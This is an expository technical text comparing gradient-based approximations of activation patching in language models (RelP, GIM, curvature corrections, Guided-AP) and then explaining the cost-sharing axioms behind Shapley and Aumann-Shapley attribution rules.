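Relevance patching (RelP) and Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) leave the forward pass unchanged but replace some derivatives in the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the rules for RelP from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output. That older method starts with the value of the metric and divides it among the activations of each earlier layer in turn, with rules designed to keep the total constant. Dividing an activation's share by the activation gives a coefficient, which RelP uses instead of the gradient and multiplies by the difference between the contrasting and clean activations. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

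GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, uses some of the same rules but treats the softmax differently.

| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Constant scale | Constant scale |
| Activation function | Constant multiplier | Ordinary derivative |
| Product of two activations | Half the derivative, for gates | Half the derivative, for gates and attention |
| Attention softmax | Optional rule with constant weights | Derivative at a higher temperature |

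Both methods treat the number by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream as a constant. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a patch changed the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the metric was the first coordinate. The plain gradient estimate was 0. With a constant divisor the estimate is −1, which is exact because the patch doesn't change the length of the stream. If the patch goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), normalisation removes the whole change, so the true effect is 0. The plain gradient correctly gives 0, but the constant divisor gives +1. Kramár and colleagues note that patched and clean activations tend to have similar lengths but may point in different directions, which favours the constant divisor.

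Many neurons use an activation function that multiplies the input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP treats this factor as constant. For SiLU, a common example, the factor is the sigmoid of x. At x = 2, the ordinary slope is 1.091, while the RelP coefficient is 0.881. The RelP coefficient is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve, so multiplying it by the change in x gives the exact change in output if a patch sets x to 0.

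If both factors of a product depend on the same activation, the product's derivative counts that activation twice. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, so the score is 180. Setting X to 0 changes the score by −180, but the gradient estimate is −360. Halving the derivative corrects the estimate. RelP halves it only at gates, where a layer multiplies two sets of activations together. GIM also halves it for the product of queries and keys and for the product of attention weights and values.

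GIM recomputes the softmax in the backward pass with a temperature of 2, so every score is divided by 2. This spreads the weights more evenly. In the three-token example, the third token's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.024, and the derivative for each of the other two scores grows at least ninefold. The two estimates still add up to much less than the joint effect of −0.786. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature by experiment, and it isn't guaranteed to give the joint effect.

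The GIM paper also acknowledges that the joint effect is not always the right target. If a patch changes only one of several redundant scores, its true effect is small, and GIM may overestimate it. GIM assumes that every patch affects all the interacting scores, because it is difficult to trace which scores a patch in an early layer would affect.

### What the altered gradients give up

The plain gradient becomes accurate as the patch gets smaller, and is exact at any size if the metric is linear along the patch. The altered gradients don't have these properties. In the example with queries and keys, suppose the patch changes X from 3 to 2.9. The true change in the score is −11.8 and the gradient estimate is −12, but the halved derivative gives −6. Halving is also wrong if only one factor depends on the patched component, because the product is then linear in that component and the full derivative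 is exact. Edin and colleagues recognise that halving is too coarse when a component affects the query and key unequally.

The most general property lost by changing the backward pass is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. The RelP rules violate it for SiLU, which a programmer can write either as a single activation function or as a gate that multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. Both versions have a slope of 1.091 at x = 2, but the rule for activation functions gives a coefficient of 0.881, while the rule for gates gives half the slope, 0.545. Rewriting the model's code could therefore change its RelP scores without changing any activation patching result.

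Two networks may have different internal components, and no method could give matching scores to components that exist in only one of them. The requirement still applies to the computation that follows a shared component. If the same function maps that component's activation to the metric in both networks, patching the activation has the same effect in both. The plain gradient is also the same, but the altered gradients may differ.

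Treating the normalisation divisor as a constant in the backward pass also violates the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input that the function doesn't depend on. A component that only changes the length of the residual stream before normalisation has no effect on the metric, but it can receive a nonzero score, as in the patch from (1, 0) to (2, 0). Linearity still holds across metrics read from the same network. The altered backward pass is linear in the signal it starts from, so the score for a weighted sum of metrics is the same weighted sum of their scores. GradDrop also violates linearity, because it takes absolute values.

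Layer-wise relevance propagation aims to keep total relevance constant from layer to layer. This resembles completeness, but it does not make RelP complete for patches. The conserved total is a sum of coefficients times activations, whereas RelP multiplies the coefficients by the differences between original and patched activations. The two totals are equal, apart from sign, only when the patch replaces every activation with zero.

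Whether RelP conserves total relevance depends on how it treats attention. Its optional attention rule holds the attention weights constant, so no relevance passes back through queries and keys. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that restoring the gradient through them breaks conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule in their tests, so the version of RelP they compared with activation patching did not conserve total relevance.

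### RelP beside the plain gradient

In a 2025 test on John-and-Mary prompts, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the plain gradient and RelP with activation patching. Each cell in the table gives the two correlations to two decimal places, with the plain gradient first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Neuron-layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
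| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

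RelP agreed with activation patching better than the plain gradient did in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The improvements were largest for neuron layers and the residual stream, where the plain gradient had performed worst. In the GPT-2 models, which have no gates, the improvement must come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions, because the other operations kept their ordinary derivatives.

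Agreement was much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. A high correlation also doesn't show that the scores are the right size, since halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The test covered only one task, in which the two prompts contained the same names in different places.

Later results for RelP are mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all settings and was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for finding circuits. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found little agreement between RelP and an edge method that averages gradients along a path. Across six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the two methods' scores for heads and neuron layers on the same example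 had an average rank correlation of 0.36.

The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task. Their overlap, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit, was 0.23. The circuits that the path method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, although the comparison doesn't show which method was closer to the true effects.

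Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found that some scores based on similar rules had the wrong sign. They tried to make Llama 3.2 3B translate from English to French without examples in the prompt. For each number in the attention heads' outputs, they computed the average difference between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none, and used the altered gradient to predict the effect of adding that difference. They then tested a random selection from the 16 numbers predicted to raise the correct word's logit the most, and some of these lowered it. The effects also changed nonlinearly with the size of the addition and depended on which other numbers changed at the same time.

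### Better circuits from less accurate effects

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the circuit-finding part of the same benchmark, where it scored connections in four models. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections, patches the rest with contrasting activations and measures how much of the model's performance remains. It combines the results for circuits of different sizes into one score, where higher is better. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM scored 2.13, compared with 0.93 for edge attribution patching and 1.56 for the better of two versions that average gradients along a path. On another measure, which ignores the signs of the connection scores, GIM performed about as well as path averaging.

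Patching every edge individually was feasible in only three of these combinations. In GPT-2, exact patching scored slightly higher than GIM on sentences with two names (2.30 against 2.24). In Qwen-2.5, GIM scored higher than exact patching on the same task (2.02 against 1.21) and on multiple-choice questions (2.47 against 0.85). An approximation can beat exact patching here because exact patching measures each edge's effect in isolation, while the benchmark patches many edges together, so interactions between them affect the score.

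The softmax change seems to account for only a small part of GIM's performance. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured how much the model's answer depended on the input words that GIM ranked highest. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2 2B, full GIM scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the constant divisor and 0.09 without the halving rule. This test ranked words in the prompt rather than internal components, but it used the same altered gradients.

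GIM succeeded at finding circuits but not at estimating the isolated effects of single components. Zhang and Wang tested it on attention heads and found it less accurate than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

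## Estimating and correcting the error

The methods in the previous section change the backward pass to avoid particular errors. A researcher can instead keep the plain gradient and estimate its error, either from second derivatives or from a few exact patches. Since an exact patch requires one forward pass, correcting a single component is worthwhile only if it takes less compute than that.

### The curvature term

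As before, f(t) is the metric after a fraction t of one component's patch, with all the other components left alone. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang used Taylor's theorem to split the isolated effect into three parts:

f(1) − f(0) = f′(0) + ½f″(0) + remainder

The gradient estimate is f′(0), so the other two parts make up its error. The term ½f″(0) is half the curvature along the patch at the clean run. The remainder comes from changes in the curvature between t = 0 and t = 1 and is zero if f is quadratic.

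Halving the length of the patch divides the curvature term by four and the remainder by about eight, so the curvature term dominates when the patch is short. Zhang and Wang show that the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch direction and L bounds how fast the curvature changes along it. This remainder is small only if the patch is short, but the two prompts determine the patch's length.

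The correction is exact for un-patching component 1 in the product function F = t₁²t₂. Starting from the fully patched state, the gradient estimate of the change in F is −2, but the true change is −1. With t₂ fixed at 1, the curvature in t₁ is 2, so the curvature term is ½ · 2 · (−1)² = +1. Adding it to −2 gives −1.

The correction does not improve the estimate for the merged product, t³. The slope and curvature of t³ are both zero at the clean run, so the corrected estimate is still 0 and the remainder is the whole effect, 1.

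### Hessian-vector products

The Hessian H is the matrix of all the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. For an activation of 1,000 numbers it has a million entries, but the correction needs only the curvature in one direction, δᵀHδ. A Hessian-vector product gives this without building the matrix:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and backpropagate to get the gradient g, keeping a record of the operations in the backward pass.
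2. Compute g · δ, which is a single number.
3. Backpropagate from that number to the activation. The result is Hδ, the rate at which the gradient changes along the patch.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, and halve it.

On Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt for all components, and the version with the correction took 2.2 seconds.

### A score for unreliable estimates

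Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag suspect estimates. Their reliability score, which despite its name is high when an estimate is unreliable, divides the curvature term by the estimate:

score = |½f″(0)| / |f′(0)|

In the product example, the score is 0.5, and the actual error is also half the size of the estimate because there is no remainder. In general, let α be the largest possible remainder divided by the size of the curvature term. If α is below 1, the error as a fraction of the estimate lies between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the score. With a score of 0.5 and an α of 0.2, the error is between 40% and 60% of the estimate.

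α depends on L, which nobody knows for a real network. Zhang and Wang estimated L by measuring the curvature at three points along each patch. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Measuring at only three points can underestimate L, so the failures don't contradict the theorem, but the estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold.

The score can reveal some components that a gradient ranking misses. In the earlier attention example, the gradient estimate is −0.020 but the true change is −0.878. The curvature term is −0.079, so the score is about 4. The score would still miss the merged product, because its estimate and its curvature term are both zero. In the backup function, both components correctly score 0, even though they interact.

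Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of the bad ones (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). These figures imply that about one estimate in six was bad, and that about 3% of the unflagged ones were bad. The score was much more accurate when the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects was excluded. Among the remaining components, a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one more than 97% of the time.

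The proposed workflow is to estimate every effect with the gradient, flag the components with high scores and correct only those estimates. Zhang and Wang report that on GPT-2 this gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the compute. But calculating the score already gives the correction, because the score's numerator is the size of the curvature term and the same calculation gives the sign. Scoring every component therefore takes as much compute as correcting every component once. Flagging saves compute only if the next step takes more compute than scoring, such as a correction in several steps.

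### Several short steps

When a patch is too long for one correction, the multi-step version divides it into K equal steps, computes a new slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the K predicted changes. Each step is K times shorter than the full patch, so its remainder is about K³ times smaller. With K steps, the bound on the total error falls to L‖δ‖³/(6K²).

With K steps, the estimate for the merged product is exactly 1 − 1/K², which is 0 for one step, 0.75 for two and 0.96 for five. In the attention example, where the true change is −0.878, the estimate is −0.098 with one step and −0.920 with five.

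### Averaging the gradient along one patch

Another way to deal with a curve is to average its slope. The isolated effect equals the average slope of f, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Averaging the gradient along one component's own patch, while all the others stay unpatched, therefore recovers it exactly for any smooth curve. In the product with t₂ = 1, the slope 2t₁ has an average of 1 between 0 and 1, so the predicted change from un-patching component 1 is −1, as it should be. In practice a researcher averages over a limited number of points, and this is the only source of error. (Averaging along a path on which all the components move together gives a different quantity.)

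*Whose Effect Is It?*, a November 2026 study of interventions on learned parts of an activation, proves that a single gradient, taken halfway between the two activations, gives the effect of patching the whole activation with only a third-order error. The gradient at the starting point generally gives a second-order error. The midpoint is more accurate because curvature, measured from there, raises or lowers both ends of the curve by the same amount, so it cancels from the difference between them. If a researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along one learned direction, this cancellation generally fails and a second-order error remains.

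To leading order, the midpoint gradient's error is f‴/24, a quarter of the one-step curvature correction's f‴/6. In the attention example, where the actual effect is −0.878, the midpoint gradient gives −0.840 and the one-step correction gives −0.098.

### Results for attention heads

Zhang and Wang compared these methods on attention heads. The errors are again averages over the five heads with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. The path average uses ten points on each head's own patch.

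| Model and task | Plain gradient | One step | Five steps | Path average | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |

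Five steps removed more than 80% of the error on sentences with two names in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, because the patches are too long for a second-order approximation and the correction overshoots. Five steps brought the error only slightly below that of the plain gradient.

The remaining errors in Pythia-410M and on factual recall are hard to explain. With enough points, the multi-step correction and the path average should both converge on the measured effect. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points, but both are off by about 40%. On Pythia-410M, increasing the path average from 10 points to 35 left its error at 18.47%. Perhaps the curves have bends too sharp for this many points to capture, or perhaps the reference experiment patches something slightly different from the path along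 which the methods take gradients.

A correction can bring a head's estimated rank closer to its true rank. In GPT-2, head L4H11, which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest true effect on sentences with two names, at 0.765. The gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. One corrected step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's score of 1.32 is high enough to flag it clearly but understates the error, which is 3.4 times the estimate.

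GIM's large errors seem concentrated in the most important heads. On a separate set of 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error across attention heads in general from 4.4% to 2.6%.

### Curvature at the component itself

A Hessian-vector product covers the whole network after the patch. It would be much simpler to use only the curvature of the component's own activation function, which has a known formula. Suppose z is the sum that enters a neuron, φ is its activation function, and m is the metric as a function of the neuron's output. The chain rule gives the full curvature with respect to z:

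curvature = m′ · φ″(z) + m″ · φ′(z)²

The neuron's own curvature, φ″(z), appears in only one of the two terms. There it is multiplied by m′, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. The other term depends on the curvature of the later layers.

Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was between 2 and 66 times as large as φ″(z) across three model families, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with φ″(z) alone left errors above 750%.

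They conclude that most of the error comes from the later layers rather than the component's own nonlinearity. That must be right for attention heads, whose outputs enter the residual stream through a linear map. For neurons, their other results suggest the opposite. Patching a neuron's output has the same true effect as patching its input sum, but it removes the activation function from the curve being approximated. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for input sums and 4.3% for outputs, so the activation function apparently caused most of the error for input sums. The low correlation shows that φ″(z) is a poor predictor of the error without m′, but not that φ″(z) is unimportant.

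### Learning the error from exact patches

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced Guided-AP, a method that needs no second derivatives. It patches a few components exactly, measures the error in the gradient estimates for them, and uses those errors to correct the estimates for the components it did not patch.

For a single prompt, the experiments allow 256 exact patches among the neurons of a layer:

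1. Estimate every effect with the gradient, and sort the neurons by the size of the estimate into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons, eight chosen at random from each group, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of these errors to the estimates of all the neurons that remain unpatched.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

Shifting all of a layer's estimates by the median sampled error works when most of the errors have the same sign, because a single shift then improves many estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign in roughly half of the layers and prompts tested. The correction uses the median rather than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median is 0.02, but the mean is 0.116, and shifting by the mean would make most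 of the estimates less accurate.

It also matters that the sample is random, because neurons with large effects are not typical of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the shift nearly doubled the total error on two of the three tasks.

The fair baseline uses the same running time to patch the largest estimates and corrects nothing. Compared with this baseline, Guided-AP lowered the error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on sentences with two names, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. It lowered the error in Qwen3-32B by 14% to 18%.

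The error was already small before these reductions. On sentences with two names, patching the largest estimates left an error of 1.29%, and Guided-AP left 0.95%. Patching the largest estimates already finds nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain comes from estimating the many small effects more accurately, not from finding important neurons. Even rounding matters at this scale, and the gains in Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23% when Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against effects computed with a more precise final step.

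Guided-AP can also use errors measured on earlier prompts to correct estimates of each attention head's average effect over many prompts of one task. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts, averaged the errors they found for each head, and added that average to the head's mean gradient estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any patching on the new prompts. Only 13% to 18% of the heads received a correction, which suggests that a few heads account for most of the error.

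The same procedure raised the error by 52% on sentences with two names in Qwen2.5-7B, and it was not shown to help with subject–verb agreement. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice that error's size. The calibration gives more weight to a head on prompts where its estimate is large, and the head's errors on those prompts may not be typical.

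Calibration is also worthwhile only over many prompts. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it breaks even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same compute for exact patches was better in every case.

### What a correction costs

Zhang and colleagues also timed the corrections on Gemma-2-9B. The ranges in the table cover the three tasks, and the error is again a percentage of the total size of the true effects.

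| Method | Seconds per layer | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.3 | 1.40–1.83% |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 19 | 1.03–1.76% |
| Four-step correction of 256 neurons | 132 | 0.93–1.76% |
| Path average for 256 neurons, four points | 73–74 | 0.92–1.76% |
| Guided-AP with 256 exact patches | 1.3–2.7 | 0.72–1.23% |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 53–125 | 0 |

Corrections based on derivatives take longer than the measurements they are meant to replace. Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. Even the one-step correction took 8 to 19 times as long per neuron as an exact patch. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches.

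Part of this gap comes from the software, since the Qwen3-8B test ran patches in batches of 16 but Hessian-vector products one at a time. But patching also needs fewer passes. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for each corrected step, while patching gives the exact answer in one forward pass.

Exact patching also takes less compute than path averages on the largest models. Zhang and Wang left path averages out of the tests on Llama-3.1-8B because ten points for each of its 1,024 heads would need 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching the same heads exactly takes 1,024 forward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, exact patching needs a thirtieth as much, or about 20 GPU-hours. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the tasks with larger models, and Zhang and Wang needed the exact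 effects anyway to score it.

Guided-AP does better because it uses its computing time for exact patches. On sentences with two names, Zhang and colleagues needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer to reduce the error to 1% by patching only the largest estimates, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, though, patching only the largest estimates reached 1% with 32 patches in 0.4 seconds, faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not reach 1%.

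Second derivatives would take little compute if one Hessian-vector product could serve every component. An appendix by Zhang and Wang describes this approach, which explains their estimate that correcting all components takes only about three times as much compute as attribution patching. The calculation combines all the patch directions and then extracts one number per component. Each number includes the component's own curvature, but also its interactions with every other component, which are not part of its isolated effect.

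Flipping the sign of each patch direction at random and averaging over many repetitions can separate a component's own curvature from its interactions with other components, because the interactions cancel. The cancellation is slow when interactions are large. Across all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined interactions of a typical head were 77 times as large as its own curvature. Reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would take about 77², or 5,900, repetitions, whereas 1,152 patches give every effect exactly. Rough estimates of the curvature still helped in choosing which heads to patch. On factual completion, with 128 patches per prompt, they lowered the error by 31% to 35% compared with patching the heads with the largest estimated effects, at equal projected compute over 10,000 prompts.

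In the backup function, F = t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂, nothing removes the interaction from the shared calculation. Neither component has any curvature of its own, and the interaction between them is −1. The shared calculation adds half of this interaction to each component's estimate as a correction, which changes both estimates from 1, the exact isolated effect, to ½. The corrected estimates are wrong as isolated effects, but they add up to the joint effect of 1.

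## Axioms from the theory of cost sharing

The isolated effects of interacting components don't add up to their joint effect, so to get scores that do, we have to decide how to divide the interaction among the components that produce it. An equal split seems natural in the backup function because the two components play identical roles, but in the product function, t₁²t₂, their roles differ. Economists have studied this kind of division since the 1950s to work out how users should share the cost of something they use together. The axioms that machine-learning researchers cite in favour of integrated gradients and Shapley values come from that work.

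### A cost to divide

Suppose a workshop makes a different product for each of n shops. Shop i's demand is the quantity qᵢ it orders, and the cost function C(q₁, …, qₙ) gives the cost of producing any combination of quantities. The cost is zero when nothing is ordered, and it never falls when an order grows. A cost-sharing rule takes the demands and the whole function C and returns a charge for each shop.

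If the cost is a sum of one term per shop, each shop can pay its own term. Shared machines, overtime or bulk discounts make the cost harder to divide. For example, if C = (q₁ + q₂)³ and the shops order 1 and 2, the total cost is 27, but the orders would cost only 1 and 8 if the workshop produced each alone. The other 18 arises because the workshop produces both, and the cost function doesn't determine who should pay for it.

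Economists therefore list properties that a fair rule should have and ask which rules have them. Seven matter here:

- Efficiency, or budget balance, requires the charges to add up to the total cost. Otherwise the workshop makes a loss, or a profit at the shops' expense.
- Additivity applies when the cost is a sum of two cost functions, such as materials and labour. A shop's charge for the sum must equal the sum of its charges for the parts, so that its bill doesn't depend on whether the accountant keeps one ledger or two.
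- Dummy requires that a shop pay nothing if its order never affects the cost. Nobody should subsidise costs that others cause.
- Scale invariance requires that the charges stay the same if a shop counts its order in dozens instead of single items. Units are a convention, and the units of different products may not be comparable.
- Demand monotonicity requires that a shop never pay less because it ordered more. A shop could otherwise lower its bill by ordering goods it doesn't want.
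- Average-cost pricing for identical goods applies when the cost depends only on the total quantity. Every unit must then have the same price, whoever orders it, so the charges are proportional to the orders.
- The upper bound for identical goods applies to the same cost functions. No shop may pay more than it would cost to supply all n shops with the quantity that it ordered itself. This protects a shop with a small order from the consequences of other shops' large ones.

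Not all economists accept the dummy axiom. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) contrasts it with the principle that equal demands should cost the same even if one is more expensive to meet. Postal services follow this principle when they charge the same for rural and urban mail, but not when they charge more for international mail. The principle is incompatible with dummy. For example, a rule that divides every cost in proportion to demand violates dummy because it charges a shop even when its order costs nothing to fill. *Fair Allocation of Production Externalities* (2007) treats the choice as one between full and partial responsibility for costs, and derives a different set of rules for each.

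Additivity has a weaker basis in fairness, but most of the theorems depend on it. In the survey *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, Moulin (2002) describes rules without additivity as a promising direction for research.

### From Shapley to the theorems of 1982

In Shapley's 1953 theory of cooperative games, each player either takes part or stays out. If the players join one at a time and each pays the increase in cost caused by their joining, a player's Shapley value is their average payment over all possible orders. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the cost that satisfies efficiency, additivity, dummy and a symmetry condition, under which players with identical roles pay the same.

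The simplest way to apply this to variable quantities is to treat each shop's whole order as one player, which gives the Shapley-Shubik rule. In the example with a cost of (q₁ + q₂)³, shop 1 would pay 1 if it joined first and 27 − 8 = 19 if it joined last. The average is 10, so shop 1 pays 10 and shop 2 pays the remaining 17. With two users, each user's charge is the average of its isolated effect and its last-in effect.

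In 1974 Aumann and Shapley extended the theory to games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually. Economists apply this extension to cost sharing by treating every small quantity of a product as a separate player. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann–Shapley Cost‐Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) studies the version for whole units, in which each unit of each product is a player. The Shapley value gives each unit's price, and a shop pays the total for its units. The example has three interchangeable units, so each costs 9 and the shops pay 9 and 18.

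Splitting the orders into smaller players can change the result. Take the product function as a cost, q₁²q₂, with orders of 1 and 1. If each order is one player, shop 1 pays 1/2. If each order consists of two halves, shop 1 pays 7/12, and with ten tenths it pays 0.65. As the pieces get smaller, its charge approaches 2/3. When a great many small pieces join in random order, the amounts of the two products stay close to the proportions of the final orders, so the process follows the straight line from zero to the full demand. This gives the Aumann-Shapley formula:

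charge to shop i = qᵢ × (average of ∂C/∂qᵢ along the straight line from 0 to q)

The derivative ∂C/∂qᵢ is the marginal cost, the rate at which the total cost rises with qᵢ. If C = q₁²q₂, the marginal costs at the point (t, t) are 2t² and t², and their averages over the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 2/3 and 1/3.

Billera and Heath proved in *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982) that Aumann-Shapley is the only cost-sharing rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, and Mirman and Tauman published a similar result the same year. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, state these axioms as additivity, dummy, scale invariance and average-cost pricing for identical goods. They include efficiency in their definition of a cost-sharing rule.

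A small case shows how the axioms fix the charges. Suppose the cost is 2q₁q₂ and the orders are 1 and 2. The axioms don't mention this function directly, but it is part of a larger one:

(q₁ + q₂)² = q₁² + 2q₁q₂ + q₂²

The left side depends only on the total quantity, so average-cost pricing divides its value of 9 into 3 for shop 1 and 6 for shop 2. Dummy and efficiency require shop 1 to pay all of q₁², which is 1, and shop 2 to pay all of q₂², which is 4. By additivity, the charges for 2q₁q₂ are then 3 − 1 = 2 for shop 1 and 6 − 4 = 2 for shop 2. The Aumann-Shapley formula gives the same numbers.

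Scale invariance extends the argument to powers of weighted totals, such as (2q₁ + q₂)², because changing the units turns them into powers of plain totals. Every polynomial is a combination of such powers, and polynomials can approximate any smooth cost function and its slopes as closely as needed.

### Rules as delivery schedules

A theorem about additivity and dummy makes it easier to compare the alternatives to Aumann-Shapley. The workshop could deliver the orders gradually, from nothing until every order is complete, and charge each shop for any increase in total cost caused by its deliveries. Any such schedule, or path, defines a rule that satisfies efficiency, additivity and dummy, as long as the schedule doesn't depend on the cost function.

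Conversely, Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proves directly that every rule satisfying additivity and dummy is a weighted average of path rules. The only remaining choice is therefore which schedules to use and how to weight them. Moulin and Vohra prove the corresponding result for whole units. They also show that, given additivity, dummy is equivalent to the seemingly weaker condition that if only one user affects the cost, that user pays all of it.

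Moulin links the main rules to ways of rationing a scarce good, which correspond to three schedules:

- Shapley-Shubik fills one shop's order completely before starting on the next. It averages over all the orders in which the workshop could serve the shops.
- Aumann-Shapley delivers to all the shops at once, in proportion to their orders, so that every order is half complete at the same moment.
- The serial rule delivers to all the shops at the same rate. A shop drops out when its order is complete, and the others continue.

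*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) introduced the serial rule for a single good that becomes more expensive to produce as output grows. The user with the smallest demand, q₁, pays 1/n of the cost of producing nq₁. The user with the next smallest demand, q₂, pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the additional cost of raising every user's quantity except the first's to q₂, and so on. In the example, the workshop first delivers one unit to each shop, at a cost of 8, and the shops pay 4 each. Shop 2 alone pays the remaining 19 for its second unit, so the charges are 4 and 23.

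The next table gives the charges when the cost is (q₁ + q₂)³, first for orders of 1 and 2, then for a much larger order from shop 2.

| Orders | Shapley-Shubik | Aumann-Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 and 17 | 9 and 18 | 4 and 23 |
| 1 and 10 | 166 and 1,165 | 121 and 1,210 | 4 and 1,327 |

Shop 1 orders the same amount in both rows. Under the serial rule its charge stays at 4, because a shop's charge never depends on the size of larger orders. Under the other two rules shop 1 pays far more when shop 2 orders more. The upper bound for shop 1 is the cost of supplying both shops with one unit, which is 2³ = 8. Only the serial rule stays below this bound in either row.

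The rules also differ in how they treat a shop that splits in two. If shop 2 registers as two shops with orders of 1 each, there are three identical shops and each pays 9 under any of the rules, so shop 2 pays 18 in total. Splitting saves it 5 under the serial rule, costs it 1 under Shapley-Shubik and makes no difference under Aumann-Shapley. *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation* (Bahel and Trudeau, 2013) reports Sprumont's proof that Aumann-Shapley is the only rule satisfying additivity and dummy under which no one gains by splitting or merging.

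### Which axioms can hold together

All three rules satisfy efficiency, additivity and dummy. Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, asked which of the remaining four axioms a rule can satisfy as well. They found that each rule satisfies exactly two:

| | Shapley-Shubik | Aumann-Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Demand monotonicity | yes | no | yes |
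| Average-cost pricing for identical goods | no | yes | no |
| Upper bound for identical goods | no | no | yes |

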